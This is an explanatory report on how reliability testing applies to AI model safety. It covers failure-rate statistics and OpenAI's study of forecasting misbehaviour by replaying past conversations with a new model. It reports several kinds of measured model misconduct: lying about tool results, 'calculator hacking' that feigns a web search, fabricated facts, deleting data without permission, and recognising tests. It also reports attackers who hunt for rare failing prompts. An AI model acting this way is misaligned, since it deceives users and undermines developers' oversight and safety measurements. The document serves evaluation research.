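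Engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. To establish how often the versions fail together, engineers would have to test the combined system, which takes as long as testing a single program.

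Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that safety doesn't depend on software being that reliable. They cite a British nuclear guideline under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

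The testing discussed so far measures a failure rate, but most developers test to find and fix problems. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call this "debug testing" and compare it with "operational testing", which draws inputs from the operational profile. They ask which method leaves users with the more reliable program once the developer has repaired every failure found.

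In their model, a program has several failure regions, each a group of failing inputs that a single repair would fix. Region *i* causes a failure in ordinary use with probability *qᵢ*, and a debug test hits it with probability *dᵢ*. If all tests come from one fixed distribution, the expected failure rate after *T* tests and perfect repairs is

$$\sum_i q_i (1 - d_i)^T$$

For operational testing, *dᵢ* equals *qᵢ*. With a single failure region, debug testing gives a better program than operational testing whenever testers are more likely than ordinary users to hit that region (*d* > *q*). With several regions, it also matters which ones the testers hit.

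In one example, 20 regions of the input space cause failures. The largest causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and the other 19 each cause a failure once in 10,000 uses. The debug testers split the input space into 20 parts, one for each region, and run the same number of tests in each. They are good at finding the large region, since each test in its part has a 5% chance of finding it, but very bad at finding the small ones.

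| Tests run | Failure rate after debug testing | Failure rate after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

Debug testing does better at first because it soon finds the large region. After that, it makes almost no progress, while operational testing slowly finds the other regions.

Debug testing can also find many failures without making the program much more reliable. Fixing 50 problems that each occur once in a billion conversations lowers the everyday failure rate by 5 in 100 million. Fixing one problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations lowers it 2,000 times as much. Frankl and colleagues call it "the debugger's nightmare" when testers keep finding failures that hardly matter.

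However, they measure a problem's importance only by how often it occurs in ordinary use, ignoring its consequences and the possibility that someone will go looking for it. A developer worried about attackers may have good reason to fix all 50 rare problems.

Operational testing is poor at finding faults that rarely cause failures. In one set of test data from Littlewood and Strigini, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of running. Frankl and colleagues conclude that when failures are this rare, debug testing is the only hope of improving the program further, but it cannot show how reliable the program has become.

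As with the hard sets described earlier, the failure rate on prompts chosen to provoke failures depends on how the testers chose them. In principle, testers could correct for this and estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. If they draw each prompt *x* with a known probability *V*(*x*), and it occurs in ordinary use with probability *D*(*x*), they can multiply each result by *D*(*x*)/*V*(*x*) and average. This works as long as *V*(*x*) is above zero for every prompt in ordinary use that can cause a failure. But testers can't make this correction for prompts that red-teamers write by hand, because nobody knows how often users would send them.

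Testers who sample some parts of real traffic more heavily than others can correct for this by weighting each part's failure rate by its share of traffic. Say a classifier flags 1% of conversations as suspicious. The developer tests 10,000 flagged conversations, of which 50 fail, and 10,000 unflagged ones, none of which fail. The flagged conversations contribute 1% × 0.5%, or 0.005%, to the overall failure rate. With no failures in 10,000 tests, the unflagged conversations could still fail up to 0.03% of the time (at 95% confidence), which would contribute 99% × 0.03%, or about 0.03%. That is about six times the flagged contribution, and it accounts for nearly all the remaining uncertainty in the overall rate.

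### What the 3/*n* limit assumes

This limit assumes the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share *c* of them, a run with no detected failures limits *cp* rather than the failure rate *p*, and the upper limit on *p* becomes 3/(*cn*). With a grader that catches 30% of failures, the upper limit from 100,000 conversations rises from 0.003% to 0.01%.

The system also has to stay the same. A developer that finds ten failures, repairs them and then reports no known failures has not observed a failure-free period. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce new faults, and that confidence in it seems to require another long period without failure. Retraining a language model can change its answers to many unrelated requests, so test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. The same is true of changes to the system prompt or the classifiers.

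Test results are not independent when one result makes another more likely. A sample of 100,000 messages might come from 20,000 conversations of five messages each. If the messages in a conversation tend to pass or fail together, the sample gives little more information than 20,000 independent tests, and the upper limit is close to 0.015% instead of 0.003%. Many conversations from the same user, or many copies of one prompt, have a similar effect.

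Finally, the test inputs have to represent the use that the claim covers. Daniels and Tudor doubt that software tests often meet this condition, and give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. A failure rate calculated from those hours would be misleading even if the arithmetic were correct, because the sample contained no leap day.

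Littlewood and Strigini say that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it is used in and can differ greatly from one site to another. A chatbot's environment includes what people are trying to get from it, so 100,000 ordinary conversations without a failure put no upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed.

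## How well replayed traffic forecasts ordinary use

Before releasing a model, a developer has no record of how the public uses it, but does have conversations people had with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether replaying those conversations with the new model predicts how often it will misbehave after release. Their study, carried out at OpenAI, is the most direct test of natural traffic as a predictor.

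### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, starts with a uniform sample of user messages from recent traffic. For each message, the researchers keep only the conversation up to that point, which they call the prefix, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders count instances of the kinds that the researchers already track. The researchers freeze the resulting forecasts and the grading instructions. After the release, they run the same graders on live conversations and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

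Let *X* be the new model, *Y* the old one and *c* a category of misbehaviour. The forecast assumes that

$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y)$$

where *r_c*(*X*) is the live rate for the new model, and *r_c*(*X* → *Y*) is the rate when the new model answers prefixes from the old model's users. OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, are of this kind, with GPT-5.5 as the old model.

The same graders count violations in both the replayed and the live traffic, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are right. If they miss half of all violations both before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured live rate perfectly while each is half the true rate.

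Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments.

They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as help with violent or nonviolent wrongdoing. The other nine mostly concern misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended, such as lying about a tool's results. All the rates are failures per 100,000 replies, so they estimate the operational failure rate, not the refusal rate. The two wrongdoing categories are the closest to a refusal rate because they cover replies in which the model helped with something it should have declined.

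GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. The team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the live results the next day. The team therefore made its final forecasts without having seen the results, although the model was already in use. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

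### Predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast based on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, the hard set described earlier, which they call Challenging Prompts. Under this forecast, the live rate will rise if a new model fails more of these prompts than its predecessor.

Nine categories have forecasts from both the simulation and the hard set, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of these, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard set in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

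The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases in two categories. Three concern extremism, where every model passed every hard prompt, so the hard set predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. The live rates were also so low that, in samples of about 200,000 conversations, the recorded fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 amounts to roughly four flagged replies becoming two. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard set in 7 of 10.

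The other two cases concern help with violent wrongdoing. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the failure rate in live traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A developer relying on the hard prompts would have expected the live rate to rise. The hard prompts gave the wrong forecast for this category at all three releases, and the simulation did so at one.

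For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard set in 9.

A hard set can also mislead because of its graders. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score for hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score, and that such translations don't break its policies.

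### Predicting the rate itself

To turn hard-set scores into forecasts of live rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

Here *x* is the failure rate on the hard prompts and *q* is the live rate. The two unknowns, α and β, were estimated from only three earlier models, so the line could easily be wrong. A third forecast assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

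The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The hard set doesn't cover the last three categories.

| Category | Live rate | Simulation | Hard set | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
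| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The simulation was very accurate for both kinds of wrongdoing. The hard set's forecast for nonviolent wrongdoing was about sixteen times too low, because GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt in that category.

The simulation forecast more accurately than the hard set in six of nine categories. A statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. However, after seeing the live results, the team had found and corrected a mistake in the hard-set estimates. The correction improved the hard set's forecasts, and the team no longer treats the result as confirming its hypothesis.

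Across 60 pairs of forecast and live rates from the three releases, the logarithms of the two rates have a correlation of 0.91. But the rates range from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so a forecast can score well just by separating common problems from rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

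### No overall gain over the previous rate

The team had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. It tested this with a standard score for probability forecasts. If the forecast rate is *p* and the observed rate is *k*, the loss per reply is

$$L = -\left[k \ln p + (1-k)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The loss is smallest when *p* equals *k*. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the prediction failed.

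This score gives common problems more weight, and a few of them largely decided the result. The simulation did much better on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would roughly triple. It lost about as much as it had gained there on fabricated facts, where its forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5. The simulation was more accurate on seven of the eleven categories of forbidden content, but the total losses across all eleven were almost equal.

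Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation because the previous rate's error is the size of the change. The previous rate must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 of those categories, and nearly right in any category that barely changed. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change a lot.

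The simulation can still warn a developer of a change that the old rates don't show, as it did with lying about tools. How much to trust such a warning depends on how often the simulation is badly wrong. OpenAI's June announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size gives a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

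The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming the rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

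### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in how the model's tools work. It can also fail because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. To separate these errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic as well as on those from GPT-5.2. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

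$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right compares GPT-5.4's simulated and live rates on the same traffic, so it measures the error from the environment. The second compares rates that differ only in their prefixes. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the older prefixes raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low.

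The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live service. It has since fixed this.

Changes in what users send also affect how accurate the forecasts are. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers drew prefixes from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. They also caution that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model that can do something quite new, because people would use it differently.

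OpenAI has used the method for later releases, but few more forecasts have been checked. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that when it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. Those figures cover only errors from the environment. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

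In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 turns, and called the method experimental. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. So most of the drop probably came from changes in the measurement or the traffic. Readers can't safely compare these rates across system cards, even when the category has the same name.

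### Simulating work with tools

Conversations in which a model edits files or sends network requests are harder to replay. The original files and services may have changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

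As a test of realism, a judge model saw the real continuation of a task alongside a simulated one and had to say which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the model producing the simulation had no extra help. When that model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

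The simulation has since predicted one change for the worse. It indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal coding work. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the real work. It warns that its staff use the models differently from customers, so the result is weaker evidence about outside use.

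### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts had a mean error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

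This is a surprisingly good result for conversations that are two to three years out of date. Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. WildChat can therefore be used to tell whether a problem occurs once in 1,000 replies or once in 100,000, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a new model is 30% safer than the last.

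Six categories are closely tied to tool use, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these than in the rest. They also report a mean error of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must average the errors differently. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. Either way, WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so a model has few chances to fail at long tasks.

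A model's private reasoning helps a grader judge whether the model meant to deceive, but outsiders usually can't read that either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the mean error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it rose about threefold for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as certain.

Replaying WildChat can also reveal problems that the original conversations don't contain. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in live use, although the original conversations were with much older models. Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat and Petri, a synthetic stress test, rank models from several companies similarly.

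### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and so look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by showing complete conversations with GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation |
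|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
| Six groups of traditional tests | 98.89% to 100% |

The model could recognize the traditional tests by their format. They contained exam-style questions, for example, or required the answer in a file named for the solution. Replayed conversations lack these signs because real people wrote them for their own purposes. In many of the live conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out what it could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

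GPT-5.2 also rarely mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be being tested for alignment. It did so in 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of tests for scheming, which check whether a model will secretly work against the people overseeing it.

The six groups tested coding, mathematics, other technical questions, scheming and cheating on tasks, and none was a set of harmful requests for the model to refuse. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests use production traffic and don't have this problem. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that models can recognise a refusal test, especially one made from real conversations.

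Newer models may be better at recognising replayed traffic as a test, at least on coding work. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so some of the difference between it and Astra's replay may come from Astra's own habits rather than flaws in the simulation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Those mentions therefore don't seem to explain Astra's lower rate of flags, although a model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

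### Rare catastrophes and determined attackers

Replaying traffic can reveal a failure only if the sample contains a conversation that triggers it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and say that a simulation of 1 million is unlikely to include it. If the conversations are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is

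$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, the developer would see nothing. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages.

A new kind of failure has to appear more than once for an audit to detect it. The team found no new kind of misalignment in about 700,000 live conversations with GPT-5.4, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of them. That limit is nearly seven times higher than the 3/*n* rule would give, because the team assumed that the audit was certain to detect a problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for as many as ten new problems. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that behaviour was fairly common.

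A larger sample would help detect rare failures that existing conversations can trigger, but not failures that depend on an ability the old model lacked, because nobody would have asked the old model to use it.

None of these experiments tested an adaptive attacker either. The prefix is already fixed when the new model replies, and the simulation ends after that one reply, so nobody can read a refusal and try again. Some of the sampled conversations may contain real jailbreak attempts, but those users were responding to the old model, and their attempts affect the measured rate only in proportion to how often they occur. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement for it.

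## Where testing on ordinary use fails

A small difference between OpenAI's simulation and its live service made one forecast about 21 times too low. When a system is put to a substantially different use, even a long record without failures may be no guide to how often it will fail there.

### Old software on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket on which it had worked well.

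The software ran in a unit that tracks which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5. The Board presumed that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

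During those 40 seconds, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On an Ariane 4 flight, the number never got that high. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit, which had identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

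More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because none could trigger it. In the earlier notation, *D*(*x*) was zero for every input that caused the failure. Engineers had tested the unit rigorously, in some respects under harsher conditions than they expected on an Ariane 5 flight, but had never tested it with the new rocket's trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced the two units with software models, partly because they considered the real ones already qualified. Simulations run after the accident with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

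### Adjusting a reliability figure for new use

If engineers know how the use of a program will change, they can sometimes work out how much less reliable it might become. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, begins with a fault that causes a failure with probability λ on each test. The chance that it stays hidden for *T* tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. Testing soon reveals a fault with a large λ, and one with a tiny λ hardly ever matters. The worst case lies in between, at λ = 1/(*T* + 1), where the chance is just under 1/(*eT*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. If a program starts with *N* faults and its developers correct each one as soon as it causes a failure, the chance of a failure on the next test is below

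$$\frac{N}{eT}$$

With ten faults and 10,000 tests, this limit is about 0.037%.

The limit holds only while the program's use stays the same. To adjust it, Bishop divides the program into segments of code and counts how often each one runs. Let *L*(*j*) be the number of lines in segment *j*, *L* the number in the whole program, *q*(*j*) how often the segment runs per test, and *q*′(*j*) how often it runs in the new use. The limit then grows by the factor

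$$S = \sum_j \frac{L(j)}{L} \cdot \frac{q'(j)}{q(j)}$$

In one of Bishop's examples, a program's main path leads to one of two branches. Almost all tests take the same branch, but the new use takes each branch equally often.

| Segment | Lines | Runs per test | Runs per new use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main path | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common branch | 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Rare branch | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |

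The average ratio is about 17, so the limit on the failure rate is about 17 times as high in the new use. Nearly all of the increase comes from the branch that testers rarely ran.

Bishop tried the method on a program that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When testers mostly chose inputs near the middle of the range and the program then received mostly extreme ones, the limit on the failure rate rose 346-fold, compared with 21% for the same change in use when they spread their tests evenly. Bishop also measured how often each of the program's 12 known faults caused a failure under different kinds of use. In the changes of use Bishop plotted, the failure rates stayed within the adjusted limits.

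The formula requires a program in which each fault sits in one segment and causes failures in proportion to how often that segment runs. A language model doesn't fit this description, because in the standard design the network performs the same kinds of calculation on every piece of text, whether the user asks for a recipe or for instructions to make a nerve agent. The ratios would all be close to 1, so the formula would predict little or no change in safety however much the requests changed. Some models send each piece of text through only a few of their subnetworks, and a developer could count how often each one runs. But an unsafe answer usually depends on many parts of the network at once, so the fault usually can't be assigned to one subnetwork.

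The formula would also have missed the Ariane fault. The faulty conversion ran for about the same length of time during Ariane 4 flights, so its ratio would have been near 1, but the values it received had changed. Bishop acknowledges that input values can change in this way but has to assume that they don't.

A later method requires no knowledge of a program's code. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, divide the inputs into classes instead. If testers run *nᵢ* tests of class *i* without a failure, and the class makes up a share *pᵢ* of the new use, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

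$$3 \times \max_i \frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

When the tests match the new use, this limit is the same as the earlier 3/*n* limit. In their example, testers run 3,000 tests across five classes, only six of them from the rarest class, and see no failures, so the limit is 0.1%. If the rarest class then grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the limit rises 51-fold, to 5.1% (a more exact calculation gives 4.0%). Testers can prepare for such a change by running 1,500 more tests, 300 in each class, which keeps the limit at 0.1% even if any one class grows by ten percentage points.

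A chatbot developer could use this method before selling its model to a customer such as a security firm, whose staff would ask about hacking far more often than the general public. It would work as long as their hacking questions resembled the ones in the tests. But someone trying to get around the model's refusals has good reason to word their questions differently from those in the tests.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

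Suppose an attacker draws prompts from a distribution *Q*, while ordinary users draw theirs from *D*. The attacker's chance of success on one prompt is the average of *f* over *Q*. Multiplying and dividing by *D*(*x*) gives

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{D(x)}\,D(x)\,f(x)$$

If *M* is the largest value that *Q*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) takes for any prompt, replacing every ratio with *M* can only make the sum larger. What remains is *M* times the ordinary failure rate:

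$$R_{\text{attack}} \le M \cdot R_{\text{use}}$$

If an attacker sends no prompt more than *M* times as often as ordinary users do, the attacker can cause failures at most *M* times as often as ordinary users cause them by accident.

This can be a useful guarantee against people who misuse a model without trying to get around its safeguards. Suppose a model fails on one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, and a group of fraudsters word their requests much as other people do but ask about fraud up to 200 times as often. The fraudsters will get a harmful response to at most 0.2% of their prompts. If one of them sends 100 prompts, the chance of at least one harmful response is at most 20%.

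The guarantee disappears when the attacker concentrates on a few unusual prompts. If the attacker sends only one prompt, and it makes up one in a billion of the prompts users send, *M* is a billion. Multiplying *M* by a failure rate of one in 100,000 gives an upper limit of 10,000 on the probability of failure, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1. If ordinary users would never send the prompt, *D*(*x*) is zero and there is no finite limit.

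For an attacker who sends only one prompt *x*, the inequality becomes

$$f(x) \le \frac{R_{\text{use}}}{D(x)}$$

The right-hand side is below 1 only if the prompt's share of traffic is larger than the overall failure rate. If that rate is one in 100,000, only greetings and a few stock questions are common enough. Developers also don't know the true rate. After *n* tests without a failure, they know only that it is probably below 3/*n*, which makes the limit 3/(*n* *D*(*x*)). The expected number of times the prompt appears in the sample is *n* *D*(*x*), so the test limits the prompt's failure rate only if that number is above three. A prompt of several paragraphs will rarely appear even twice, and attackers can make their prompts as long and unusual as they like.

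### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two hypothetical systems, Scatter and Cluster, each fail on one in 100,000 ordinary prompts. Scatter has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on any given prompt. Cluster always fails on one family of prompts, which makes up one in 100,000 of the prompts users send, and never fails on anything else.

| | Scatter | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
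| Chance that 100,000 ordinary prompts cause no failure | 37% | 37% |
| Chance that 1,000 ordinary prompts cause a failure | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that 1,000 prompts from someone who knows the family cause a failure | 1% | 100% |

Counting failures on ordinary prompts can't distinguish the systems. A test on those prompts might distinguish them only if responses that came close to failing showed some sign of it.

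An attacker's skill makes no difference against Scatter, and a prompt that worked once is no more likely than any other to work again. An attacker who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰). If 1,000 people each send 1,000 prompts, about ten of them will succeed.

Against Cluster, 1,000 people sending ordinary prompts at random would also include about ten who succeed. But if one of them posted the prompt online, all 1,000 would succeed on their next attempt. Attackers may also be able to use the system's replies to find the family instead of searching at random. Someone who sends only prompts from the family, in the proportions that ordinary users send them, has an *M* of 100,000. At that value the inequality allows a success rate of 100%, and the attacker achieves it. So nobody can improve on the inequality without knowing more about where the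 failures are.

The developer's measured failure rate can also quickly become outdated. If a shared prompt from Cluster's family spreads until it makes up one in 10,000 prompts, the everyday failure rate rises from 1 to about 11 in 100,000, even though the model has not changed.

Cluster is much easier to repair, though. A developer that finds the family first can block it and bring the failure rate to zero, while no single repair would help Scatter. A developer can find out which kind of system it has by repeating the prompts that caused failures, if the test found any. A test of a million ordinary prompts should find about ten failures. Sending each of those prompts 100 more times would cause about 1,000 failures in Cluster and most likely none in Scatter. Real models fall somewhere between the two, since some of their failures recur when testers repeat the prompt and others don't.

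### Measuring effort instead of time

Bev Littlewood, who studied failure-free testing with Strigini, also led an attempt to measure security the way engineers measure reliability. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) objected that the official security ratings of their day described only how carefully developers had built a system. They wanted a numerical measure of how well it resisted attack, which the ratings did not provide.

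Reliability engineers count failures per hour or per use. For deliberate attacks, that makes little sense, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money and skill as well as hours. Effort also covers work that the system's owner never sees, such as studying the system offline or practising on a different one. If *E* is the effort that an attacker needs for the next breach, the system's security is the probability that it survives an effort of *e*:

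$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

Measuring security by the hours of attack per breach separates how hard a system is to breach from how much people attack it. Suppose a system suffers one breach for every 500 hours of attack. If attackers spend 1,000 hours a month on it, it will have about two breaches a month. If it becomes a more attractive target and they spend 10,000 hours, it will have about 20, although it is as secure as before. The failure rate in a chatbot's traffic also depends on both quantities, so a low rate can mean that the model is hard to attack or that few people are trying.

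Littlewood and colleagues left many questions open, including whose effort to count. If breaches occurred at random, only the total effort would matter, and 1,000 people who each spent an hour would be as dangerous as one person who spent 1,000 hours. They doubted this, because casual attackers may all try the same few ideas, while someone who persists will run out of those and have to think of new ones. But a group that divided up the work might do better than the same number of people working separately.

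The reward an attacker expects determines how much effort they will spend, and it need not match the owner's loss. Even failed attempts can be worth something. If a system has a fixed number of possible passwords and someone has tried most of them without success, they could sell the list of failures to another attacker. A chatbot's refusals may be valuable in the same way, because an attacker can learn from each one what not to try again.

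Breaches are also hard to count, because the system's owner and the attacker may each miss some. Littlewood and colleagues therefore imagined an all-seeing observer who would know the true number. Breaches of a chatbot can be even harder to recognise. Someone who asks for dangerous chemistry may not know enough to tell whether the answer would work, and the developer's grader may misjudge it too.

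They also couldn't say how the chance of a breach changes as an attacker keeps trying. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would make success less likely over time, but they also learn from their failures, which would make it more likely. The two effects might cancel out. They did say that security has no fixed operational profile, because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent ones that nobody had thought of. The distribution *Q* in the earlier inequality therefore keeps changing during the attack.

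### What happened when students attacked a computer system

To collect data, members of the group invited students to break into a real system. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) describe this pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which they believed was the first of its kind. The target was a network of 22 workstations that other people were using as normal. The attackers were 13 final-year computer engineering students with ordinary user accounts. Over seven weeks, they each worked alone and reported the time they spent, what they tried and what they gained.

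About two-thirds of the methods the students used were standard ones they mostly knew beforehand. The most common method worked for all nine students who tried it, and seven of them went on to gain full control of the system. Almost half of the reports arrived in the first few days.

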